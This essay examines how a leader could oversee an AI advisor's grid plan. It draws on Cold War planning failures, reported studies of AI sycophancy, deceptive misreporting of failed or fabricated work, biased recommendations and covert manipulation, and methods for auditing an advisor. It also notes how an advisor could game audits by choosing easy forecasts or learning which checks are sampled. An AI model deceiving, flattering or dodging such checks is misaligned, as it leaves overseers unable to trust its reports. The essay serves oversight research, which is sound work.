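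The leader also can't tell an aligned advisor from a misaligned one by reading its reports if both would write the same two pages. An aligned advisor might leave out the regional grids to spare her a distraction, while a misaligned one might leave them out because its objective favours the backbone. Emmons and colleagues show that a person can still form accurate beliefs when an assistant hides things from her, provided she knows its policy for hiding them, but the leader is still trying to find out her advisor's policy.

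Results will help the leader more than reports do, at least for tasks that finish quickly. A user can find out whether the hidden versions of CUDA are incompatible by trying to install one, but the leader can't build both grids to compare them.

### Honesty as a separate rule

The leader could instead give the advisor fixed rules to be honest and defer to her, whatever it calculates about her interests. In Nayebi's proposal of this kind, the system has five separate objectives: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and being useful. Nayebi weights them so that even the largest possible gain in usefulness cannot outweigh a single false statement or a failure to wait for approval. He proves that, in the single-round version of the game, the best policy for such a system is always to wait and never to lie, even when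 the person knows less than the system or makes mistakes.

These rules protect the leader's right to decide, but they may not give her the information she needs. Nayebi counts a system as truthful if every sentence it utters is true, so a system that says nothing counts as truthful. An advisor that reported the ten-year rate of late deliveries but left out the much worse rate for the past two years would also count. His proof that the person benefits on average requires her to be vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense, but a leader can be vigilant in that sense and still approve every bad plan.

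Always deferring to the leader can also lead to worse results. In the file example without messages, an assistant that always waits gets a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. In Tong's example, always asking would be worse than never asking, because the chief executive would approve every time and the reviews would reduce the average payoff from 49 to −51. A request for approval is a useful warning only if the system does not make it every time. If the advisor must always ask, the warning has to come from its reports instead. Always asking could also do harm in an emergency, when a system running the grid might have to wait for a leader who is asleep.

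Developers must also train the system to follow the rules. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning the five objectives lead to only a small probability of breaking the rules, and says the remaining difficulty lies in the data and the evaluation. As in the problem Lang and colleagues describe, if the people who score honesty see only part of the facts, training may reward false statements that look true to them.

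When an advisor's aims do differ from the leader's, Tian treats honesty and obedience as separate conditions that must hold jointly. The advisor acts after it reports, so it could give a false report and then act in whatever way suits it best. A leader who tests its reports and its obedience separately could miss that combination. To get truthful reports from such an advisor, she may also have to let it benefit from what it knows. Economists call this benefit an information rent.

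A stricter rule would forbid misleading omissions, perhaps by requiring the advisor to list every assumption that could alone reverse the choice of grid. She could read ten of them in less than an hour, which is little time for a decision of this size. But the advisor would need to know her aims well enough to tell which assumptions belonged on the list, and someone with access to the plan model would have to check that the advisor had not left any out.

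## What happened when human staffs held the only detailed plan

Leaders have always depended on people who knew more than they did, and most leaders have not become figureheads. If delegation normally works, the worry about AI advisors may be exaggerated, as the sceptical commenter under the LessWrong post suspected. We can partly test this objection against three American cases from the early 1960s, whose records are now largely declassified. All three are notorious, so we can't use them to estimate how often leaders lose control to their staffs. They are more useful for learning how it happens and how anyone finds out.

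### The first integrated nuclear war plan

The closest parallel to the grid plan is SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962. It was the first American plan to combine the nuclear forces of all the services in one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The Air Force wanted its Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the long-range bombers, to write the plan, and argued that whoever kept the target list needed powerful computers. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes how Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, warned President Eisenhower in August 1960 that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, would find it very difficult to review a plan that another body had drawn up. Eisenhower gave SAC the job anyway. Two months later, a Navy inquiry concluded that SAC used computers for less than 5% of its targeting work.

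General Thomas Power commanded SAC and also directed the new planning staff, most of whom were SAC officers. They began with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut these to 3,729 installations, and grouped those around 1,060 aim points. A special category of secrecy kept the details from almost everyone else. Burr thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the plan itself. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs had a few weeks at most to review the plan before they approved it on 2 December 1960.

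Much of the plan's size came from the Joint Chiefs' policy of requiring a 90% probability of severe damage to the most important targets. When Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, visited the planners in February 1961, the Pentagon's head of research told him that a 70% requirement would halve the forces needed and a 99% requirement would double them. These figures match a simple model in which each weapon has the same independent chance of destroying a target, so the number of weapons needed is proportional to the logarithm of the acceptable chance of failure. The logarithm of 0.3 is about half that of 0.1, and the logarithm of 0.01 is exactly twice it. Unlike the 0.3 in the grid plan, the 90% was in the leaders' own instructions, but few of them could have said how it affected the forces needed.

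McNamara asked how many weapons the planners' rules would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had about eleven times the explosive power of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

### What Kennedy learned

On 13 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, briefed President Kennedy on the plan. The text of the briefing, *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1961), describes Kennedy's 14 options. All were for the same kind of war, but they differed in how long the forces had had to prepare. Option 1 would launch the 1,004 bombers and missiles that were always on alert, carrying 1,685 weapons. Option 14 assumed at least 14 hours of preparation and would launch all 2,244 bombers and missiles, carrying 3,267 weapons.

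Lemnitzer openly told Kennedy that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". Kennedy could withhold most strikes on the Soviet Union's European satellites, or even order no direct attacks on cities, but Lemnitzer warned that leaving out any part carried "grave risks". Later waves of bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy the air defences, and nobody could rework the plan quickly after the order to carry it out. He added that fallout would kill many millions even if the attack spared the cities. All of this may have been true, but some of it was true only because the planners had built a plan that worked badly if carried out only in part.

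Kennedy also had a source outside SAC. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, had written a 31-page memorandum proposing a much smaller attack as an alternative. Even this dissent reached Kennedy as a summary. An Air Force major condensed the memorandum for General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, who gave Kennedy the shorter version. The version in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy* calls SIOP-62 "a rigid, all-purpose plan" and warns that nobody could hold back selected parts of the alert force once it had launched.

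*Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19* contains Kennedy's questions for Power. Kennedy asked whether he was right to assume that he could stop the attack at any time if the enemy surrendered. He also asked whether the planners could call off the remaining weapons assigned to a target after the first had destroyed it.

The surviving record of his meeting with Power the next day is short and contains almost no answers. Power talked instead about how little the United States knew about Soviet missile sites. He said that usable photographs covered only 10% of the country and showed 20 launch pads, so there might be many times more elsewhere. If that tenth were typical, there would be 200 in all. Lemnitzer and Taylor disputed both the 10% figure and his conclusion. A day later the intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers that could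 hit the United States. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where such missiles were most likely to be. Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the number at about 50.

Lemnitzer defended the plan in writing on 11 October and promised more flexibility in the next version. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) concludes that Kennedy still had no military alternative to the massive attack.

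The ability to change the decision was the part of the three-part test that failed most clearly. Kennedy could refuse to start a nuclear war, and he was privately writing to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to avoid one. But if he decided to fight one, he had little say in what kind of war it would be. The failure to learn in time was less complete, because he had learned that the plan was rigid within eight months of taking office, though he still lacked much of the detail. In January 1962 he was asking about Poland. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the attack would have killed an estimated 2.3 million people there.

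No available document shows that SAC lied to a president about what the plan would do, although SAC did oversell its computers. An admiral who had been deputy director of the planning staff said in 1980 that overkill had served SAC's prestige and budget. He came from a rival service, but the motive he described is plausible, and SAC could have acted on it without lying.

Rivals and outsiders exposed most of the problems. In November 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, inspected the plan. According to Burr, Power's staff cooperated only because Kistiakowsky carried a letter giving him nearly the authority of the Secretary of Defense. Eisenhower later said the scale of the plan had frightened the devil out of him, but he had less than two months left in office. Army and Navy commanders complained that the planners counted only blast damage and ignored fire and radiation.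 General David Shoup, the head of the Marines, reportedly asked whether the attack could spare China if China was not in the war. Power is said to have replied that he had hoped nobody would think of that, "because it would really screw up the plan".

### Thirty years of revision

Identifying the plan's faults was not enough to fix them. Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, reports that Power was unimpressed by the criticism and meant to continue under the existing instructions. The Joint Chiefs then issued more detailed instructions, and the planners took eight months to produce SIOP-63, which came into force in August 1962. It had five attack options, but the planners still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area.

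The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that McNamara, meanwhile, wanted tables as well as a briefing. For each option, they were to show the weapons used, the expected damage and casualties, and the Soviet forces likely to survive. He sent Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst, to represent him while the staff worked out the figures, an early use of an independent analytical office. This gave the leaders more information, but they could still get a different plan only by asking the same staff to write one.

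Richard Nixon was briefed on the nuclear war plan a week after taking office in 1969. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005) traces his administration's long search for smaller strike options. A 1974 directive ordered commanders to develop a range of them, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020). Presidents did not get limited options until the late 1970s and early 1980s.

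A two-year Pentagon review that ended in 1991 found much the same excess that Burke and Kistiakowsky had complained about in 1960. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported that planners were still assigning four or more weapons to some targets and demanding unnecessarily high probabilities of damage. A former senior official complained that they seemed to have targeted "almost every telephone pole". The review proposed relaxing these rules and removing many targets. By January 1992 the Pentagon had cut the number of targets by more than a third since the fall of the Berlin Wall (Los Angeles Times, 1992), though part of that cut was due to the end of the Soviet bloc rather than better checking.

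Congress's auditor, the GAO, got much less far in an audit from the same period. It could not see the policy documents or the detailed targeting plans, and said this limited its ability to verify that the process worked as officials described. The Pentagon agreed that the GAO's report was factually accurate, but that agreement offers little reassurance because the Pentagon had supplied the facts.

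### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, five months before the nuclear briefing, about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had trained the exiles, and the officials who planned the landing also told Kennedy how likely it was to work. They largely kept the agency's analysts, who worked in a separate branch, out of the assessment.

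The Joint Chiefs reviewed an early version of the plan and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later said he had meant about three chances in ten, but the report did not include that number. Kennedy then asked for a less conspicuous landing, so the planners moved it from a town near the mountains to a bay surrounded by swamp. Exiles who failed to hold the beach at the first site could have escaped into the mountains and fought on as guerrillas, but the new site was some 80 miles from the mountains. Kennedy seems to have gone on believing that the exiles could escape to the mountains.

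Kennedy had the power to change this plan and used it, but he did not understand in time what his changes had done to its chances. It is harder to say whether anyone meant to mislead him. The planners believed in the operation, and enthusiasm could explain most of their optimism. But Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, later wrote in unpublished notes that they had expected Kennedy to authorise whatever success required once the crisis came. If so, they left him with a mistaken idea of what he was approving, even if everything they told him was true.

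The defeat exposed the gap within days, and inquiries by Taylor and the CIA's inspector general filled in the details. Kennedy responded in June with directives in which he told the Joint Chiefs to advise him directly and shifted responsibility for large paramilitary operations towards the Defense Department. The experience may explain why his questions to Power in September were so pointed.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

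On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, officials in Washington received reports of a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air raids the same day, and Congress soon gave him broad authority to use force in Vietnam. The second attack never happened, as Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), argued in a classified 2001 study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*.

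The NSA had intercepted North Vietnamese messages and chose which to report. Hanyok concluded that officials received only the messages that supported the story of an attack. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), the reports left out nearly 90% of the intercepts that contradicted that story. The wording of one reported message also seems to have changed. A field station's translation said that the North Vietnamese had "sacrificed two comrades", but the NSA's version referred to two ships instead.

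Johnson's officials also had an independent source, the commander at the scene. Within hours, he cabled that many of the reported torpedoes looked doubtful, that no one on his own ship had made a visual sighting, and that Washington should evaluate the evidence fully before acting. But officials gave more weight to the intercepts because these appeared to confirm the attack. An independent warning may do little good if the leader's other source looks more authoritative.

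The main failure was again that Johnson did not learn in time what the intercepts showed. It is less clear that he would have acted on the full set, since Hanyok writes that he already wanted the authority Congress gave him.

According to the press account in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok*, Hanyok concluded that NSA officers deliberately distorted the intelligence to cover up their own mistakes. Others at the agency disagreed. Louis Giles, its director of policy, called Hanyok's case against the second attack convincing but contested other parts of the study in a rebuttal, National Security Agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). Hanyok defended his account in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

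Exposure took 41 years. According to History News Network, the researcher Matthew Aid requested the study in 2004 and went to the New York Times when he learned that senior NSA officials were trying to block its release. The NSA published it in late 2005.

### Where the parallel with AI holds and where it breaks

Judging by these cases, the objection seems only half right. Leaders could still say no, but that was often little help when they didn't know what they were approving or had no alternative to choose. The same could happen with an AI advisor. SAC won control of the plan partly because people believed in its computers, and people would presumably make a similar case for letting an AI system hold the plan model. An AI advisor could also give the leader of the country with the old grid 14 options that differ only in when construction starts.

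In these cases, someone outside the planning staff, or someone willing to speak against it, usually rescued the leader. The Navy had its own experts on nuclear weapons and its own reasons to find fault with SAC. Officers can also resign or talk to journalists. Suppose that 300 people work on a plan with a serious flaw, and each has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is about 95%. If 300 copies of one AI system respond in the same way to the same facts, the chance stays at 1%. The actual gap would be smaller, because copies see different material and would not behave identically, and officers are not fully independent of each other. A government could try to recreate this disagreement through multiple advocacy, in which several advisors argue for different options, but advisors with the same training might not disagree where it matters.

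The slow pace of planning also helped the human critics, who could object during the eight months it took to prepare SIOP-63. An AI advisor might replace a plan before anyone had finished checking it. On the other hand, a leader with an AI advisor could perhaps get a revised plan in an afternoon, while Kennedy could not get a version of SIOP-62 that left out China that quickly.

AI advisors are also easier to study than generals in some ways. Nobody took minutes when Eisenhower approved the targeting concept behind SIOP-62 in February 1960, and the record of Kennedy's meeting with Power fills about a page. Officials could keep every draft an AI advisor wrote, but that would help only if outsiders could read them. The Navy opened its files on SIOP-62 to historians in 1981 and soon classified them again.

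Kennedy could ask Power a question once or twice, and Power would remember the first time. With a saved copy of an AI advisor, officials could ask the same question a hundred times, changing one fact or the asker's apparent wishes each time. They could also use McNamara's method by applying the advisor's rules to a case like Nagasaki, where they already know what one bomb did.

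## How AI advisors report and how people take their advice

Researchers already question commercial AI systems as officials could question a saved copy of an advisor, and the reports they get are often misleading. Other researchers study whether people notice when an AI system gives them misleading advice.

### Agreeing with the leader

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) recounts an early study in which Sharma and colleagues added signs of the user's opinion to questions for AI assistants. Even weakly expressed beliefs could shift the answers towards agreement.

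Agreement alone doesn't prove sycophancy, because the user may be right. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) therefore asks each model twice. The model first judges an unspecified person's opinion or action, then receives the same text as a message from the user. The paper counts it as sycophancy if, for example, the model judges that the unspecified person behaved badly but tells the user that she behaved well. A gentler tone doesn't count, because the paper compares only the model's positions.

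An AI advisor is sometimes right to change its answer when the user objects. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, in which a model drops a correct answer after the user objects, from progressive sycophancy, in which it drops a wrong one. A leader who tells the advisor about a port closure, for example, wants it to change its estimate.

Sycophancy makes the advisor's agreement less informative. Suppose the leader has a hunch about which of two grid designs is better, and such hunches are right 60% of the time. The advisor's own judgement is right 80% of the time, independently of hers. If she mentions her hunch and the advisor agrees, her confidence should rise to about 86%. But if the advisor sides with her in half the cases where its own judgement differs, its agreement should raise her confidence only to about 69%. Each objection is as informative as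 before, but she hears half as many.

Leaders have always had flatterers, so flattery from AI advisors matters most if AI systems flatter more than people do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes research on personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. According to *Sweet Talkers*, Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm and empathic makes them more sycophantic. A company that made its advisor more pleasant to use might therefore make it less reliable.

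The effect of sycophancy on users is less clear. *SWAY* (2026) cites work in which sycophantic answers made people more confident in their views without necessarily making those views more accurate. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that users do not always trust a system more when it agrees with them more, and that the effect depends on the task and on how the system expresses agreement.

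The leader can reduce sycophancy by changing how she words her prompts. *SWAY* also describes experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and writing in the first person increased it. "Which design is cheaper over forty years?" is therefore probably a better prompt than "I think the backbone is cheaper."

### Reporting work that did not happen

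An advisor can also misreport its own work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 AI models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a file that did not exist. Nobody asked the models to hide anything. When the researchers disabled the tools for reading a file, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, the best result, and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. In another test, the researchers left a readable file with a similar name in the same folder, and GLM-4.5 used it without saying so in 90% of cases. Some models made up a missing document, saved it and presented it as a download. Changing the instructions to discourage this behavior brought only limited improvement.

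Strict output formats made the problem much worse. Some tasks, for example, required a multiple-choice answer, which leaves no obvious place to say that the file would not open. A two-page template for the leader's briefings could have the same effect if it has a box for the recommendation but none for what went wrong.

Guo and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models also misreport their work, especially when something in the task encourages it, as Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, found with nine more recent ones. They wrote 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional settings. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and materials, but one adds an inducement to misreport, which may be a threat, a reward, a gap in the checking or a conflict between goals. In one case, an editor warns the agent that missing a deadline will mean failure and possible replacement.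 An AI judge then decided whether the agent had misrepresented facts that it had in front of it. (On a sample of 100 cases, the judge agreed with human raters 97% of the time.)

The rates were highest in long tasks, where new facts arrive along the way and the agent should correct its earlier reports:

| Share of long tasks with deception | No inducement | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 3% | 99.6% |
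| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58% | 83% |
| Average of nine models | 31% | 87% |

Grok 4.5 appeared almost perfectly honest until it had an incentive to be dishonest or met an obstacle. A leader who tested it only in calm conditions would have learned very little about how it would report in a crisis.

Misreporting also varied by field. With an inducement, the models misreported 73% of the time in law and public governance but only 37% in software engineering. Xu and colleagues suggest the rate was lower in software because programmers can run tests that expose false claims. Most of the grid plan is closer to public governance in how easily its claims can be tested.

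These figures do not mean that an AI advisor will lie to its leader 87% of the time. Some of the inducements come close to asking for the distortion, as when a department tells the agent to keep its original conclusion without reopening the review, so an agent that complies is partly following orders. Blatant pressure can also reduce deception. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of inducements on Claude Opus 5 from one to four, its deception rate on tool-use tasks fell from 59% to 19%, because it refused the task much more often. But single, mild inducements are common in ordinary work. An official creates one, perhaps without meaning to, by writing that the leader has already announced the backbone.

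Developers run their own tests before releasing a model, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests reportedly showed more deception.

### Advice that depends on the user's wealth

An AI advisor's recommendations can change with what it knows about the user, even when the request stays the same. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which AI agents recommended flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes to 32 invented people. Depending on the trial, the agents could look up a person's profile or read their emails. The requests gave no hint of income (one was "I have a meeting in Chicago"), and the agents always chose from the same 200 options.

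Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier people. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. Wealthy travellers may well want better seats, so this could be good service, but it is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Even then, the flights Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended averaged $336 for wealthy people and $128 for poor people. With the same request, the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price.

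Hiding personal information from the agents worked only partly. Blocking financial details removed most of the gap, but blocking employment details raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial details it could still see. Limiting how much an agent could read did not reliably help either. Claude Opus 4.8's gap on flights was $59 when it could read the whole inbox but $248 when it could read only two emails.

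Setting a maximum price nearly closed the gap for most of the capable models. This is partly because a low maximum leaves little room for a gap, and partly because a number is harder to reinterpret than a word like "cheap". A leader who wants a cheap grid might do better to tell the advisor the most she is willing to spend.

All the users in these trials were invented, and nobody bought anything. For a head of government, the information that matters would probably be her politics rather than her finances. An advisor that had read her speeches might infer that she would pay more to avoid building in her own region, and might then leave out some options without telling her. Priyanshu and colleagues did not test anything like this.

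Outsiders can influence the advice too. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and urgent language, even though it had access to the user's financial constraints. Training smaller models on such cases made their decisions up to 29 percentage points more accurate. A transformer manufacturer that wanted the backbone contract might sway an advisor without such training by planting similar material where the advisor would find it.

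### Wrong answers that people accept

In 2024 there seemed to be good evidence that an ordinary training method makes an AI system's mistakes harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce answers that people would approve of. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, then had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The training made people approve of the models' work more often but barely improved the work. In one version of the question-answering experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

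Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the texts so short that, in 86–88% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The automated judge that scored the answers during training did not receive the texts. When they fixed these problems in one version of the experiment and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people, and accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

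Wen and colleagues' figures therefore probably overstate what happens in normal training. However, their faulty set-up resembles the leader's situation in that the model could not find the right answer and the judge could not check it. The model could improve its score only by sounding more convincing. Training an advisor to plan electricity grids might have the same problem, because a plan's results take so long to appear.

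### AI systems against expert persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, without knowing which, and rated it again.

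The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had about eight hours of paid time to research the policies and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI systems moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system by 21 pence.

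The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People also could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they felt their partner had lied.

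This suggests that giving the leader only two pages helps protect her, because the advisor can then make only about as many claims as a person could. She would lose this protection if she then questioned the advisor in a chat, though doing so is otherwise sensible.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026. In the policy experiments, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring about the influence of a single conversation, but less so if a leader consults her advisor every day or acts on its advice the same day.

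### Assistants with a hidden aim

Persuaders in those experiments argued openly for a position. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied assistants that hid their goals. Each of the 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, involving either purchases or emotional problems. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. Some assistants tried to help. Others had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and some of these were also given psychological tactics to use.

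In the purchasing scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with a manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with a helpful one (the paper gives both figures). The difference was similar in the emotional scenarios, at about 42% compared with 13%. A hidden aim was enough to make the assistant manipulative, since adding psychological tactics made little difference to people's choices.

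Most people did not seem to notice the manipulation. In the purchasing scenarios, 87% of those who dealt with the simpler manipulative assistant called it helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about ulterior motives directly, so others may have had unspoken suspicions. When the assistant also used psychological tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. An assistant that uses these tactics may therefore be easier to catch than one that just gives bad advice in a normal tone.

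### From volunteers to a head of government

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople who spent a few minutes on a task that mattered little to them, so it is hard to say whether a head of government would do better or worse.

The leader would probably know more, though this may help only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI systems beat human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more.

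Her staff could help more. If ten of them dealt with a manipulative advisor separately, and each had an independent 13% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 75%. That person would still have to tell her, and she would have to believe it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were strangers to their audience, and that AI systems may not have the same advantage over people the audience already knows and trusts. A longtime aide might have a better chance of changing her mind than a champion debater.

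On the other hand, a busy leader may spend no more time on the two pages than Wen and colleagues allowed their evaluators. She may also hear the same flattery from her staff as from the advisor, in which case their agreement is weak evidence. Training, colleagues and high stakes did not stop American forces from nearly boarding the Chinese ship. A trial in which senior officials used an AI advisor for several months, with some deliberately flawed advice mixed in, would resolve more of these uncertainties than another online experiment.

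### Error, sycophancy and other aims

Suppose the advisor reports a 0.3 chance that the transformers will be late, when the evidence supports 0.6. How the leader should respond depends on why the figure is wrong.

The advisor may have misread the shipping records, which would be an ordinary error. It would then probably report the same 0.3 to anyone who asked, whatever they seemed to want to hear. Better data, or a second person reading the same records, should fix the error.

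If the advisor reported 0.3 because the leader had praised the backbone, that would be sycophancy, and better data might not help. A staff member could test for it by asking the same question while appearing to favour the regional grids. If the answer changed to 0.6, the leader should keep her preferences out of her questions. The wealth experiments suggest this may not be enough if the advisor can infer her preferences from her emails.

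The advisor might also report the low figure to serve some other aim, such as selling transformers. It might then report 0.3 no matter who asked, as it would if it had made an honest mistake. Rereading the records could correct this figure but could not stop the advisor from skewing the next one, so the leader would also need to test the advisor for hidden aims or replace it.

The experiments do not always show which of these is the cause. An agent that claims to have read a file, after an error message showed that the file could not be opened, is not simply mistaken. But it may have no further aim, because training may have rewarded work that only looked finished. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that some agents take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option that suits what the user can afford, which would be a misunderstanding rather than an attempt to sell expensive tickets. The assistants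 in Sabour and colleagues' study did pursue another aim, but only because the researchers had given it to them. A leader who took every false report as a sign of disloyalty might replace her advisor with one that made false reports for the same ordinary reasons.

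## Auditing the advice and the plan

Whatever made the advisor report 0.3, somebody has to notice that the figure is wrong. The leader can appoint auditors, meaning people who examine the advisor's work on her behalf. They can't hope to understand a thousand assumptions and all their interactions, but much of the checking doesn't require that. (Testing the advisor's own aims is a separate job with its own methods.)

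### Checks that do not require the whole plan

The simplest check is to trace a number to its source. If the plan model cites shipping records for the 0.3, the auditors open the records and count the late deliveries. This would have caught the agents in Guo and colleagues' experiments that quietly used a different file or made one up. Officials discovered the mistake about the Chinese ship this way. This check won't help if the records are wrong.

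Auditors can also redo a calculation using a different method. They might take the cost per kilometre of lines that other countries finished recently and multiply it by the length of the backbone. If they get 70 billion and the advisor got 43.6 billion, at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong. But a rough estimate like this could easily be off by 15%, or 6.5 billion, while the two designs differ by only 2.4 billion. The leader can therefore use this method to catch a severe underestimate, but not to choose between the designs.

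Forecasts take longer to check, but the auditors don't need to know how the advisor made them. They ask the advisor for the probabilities of events whose outcomes will soon be known, store the answers where the advisor can't edit them, and wait. A common scoring method, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the advisor gives a 0.3 probability that a delivery will be late, the forecast scores 0.49 if the delivery is late and 0.09 if it is on time. If 60% of deliveries are late, an advisor that always forecasts 0.3 will average 0.33, and one that always forecasts 0.6 will average 0.24.

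One late delivery raised the leader's confidence that the chance of a late delivery is 0.6 only from one half to two thirds. If 12 of 20 deliveries came late, the same reasoning would raise the odds from even to about 47 to 1. This assumes the deliveries are independent, but a single port closure could delay all 20.

The auditors should choose the questions, because an advisor that chose its own could build a good record by picking easy ones. Even then, the auditors will never be able to score some of the forecasts that matter most. For example, if the leader builds the regional grids, nobody will find out what the backbone would have cost.

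### Fifty checks on a thousand assumptions

Suppose the auditors have time to investigate 50 assumptions, chosen at random, and can always recognise a false one. If 30 of the thousand are false, each check has a 97% chance of missing them. The chance that all 50 checks miss is 0.97^50, or about 22%, so the auditors find at least one false assumption about 78% of the time. (The figure is 79% if they never draw the same assumption twice.)

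If only one assumption is false and it decides the choice of grid, auditors who check 50 assumptions have only a 5% chance of finding it. Checking 100 raises the first figure to about 95% but the second only to 10%. The auditors would have to check 950 assumptions to have a 95% chance of finding the one that is false.

Random checks are therefore a good way to measure how careless the advisor is in general. If the auditors check 50 assumptions and find five false, about a tenth of the plan's assumptions are probably false and the leader should send it back. A clean result offers only limited reassurance, because even if the plan contained 58 false assumptions, the auditors would have roughly a 5% chance of finding none of them.

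The auditors should draw the sample themselves, after the advisor has submitted a final version. If the advisor knew which 50 they would check, it could get only those right.

### Assumptions that would reverse the decision

The auditors can do much better by checking the assumptions that matter most. To find them, they can set one assumption at a time to the highest and lowest values they consider plausible, rerun the plan model, and note whether the recommended design changes. That takes 2,000 runs. If ten assumptions can reverse the choice, the auditors can spend five checks on each, perhaps with different records or experts. Their chance of checking the decisive assumption rises from 5% to nearly 100%, provided it is on their list.

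Testing one number at a time may not be enough. The backbone is 2.4 billion cheaper, so an error of 1.5 billion in either the price of copper or the cost of land would not reverse the choice, but both errors together would. To test every pair at its high and low values, the auditors would need about two million runs. At one second each, that is 23 days on one computer, or less than six hours on a hundred. Groups of three would take the hundred computers five months, so the auditors would have to judge which groups to try.

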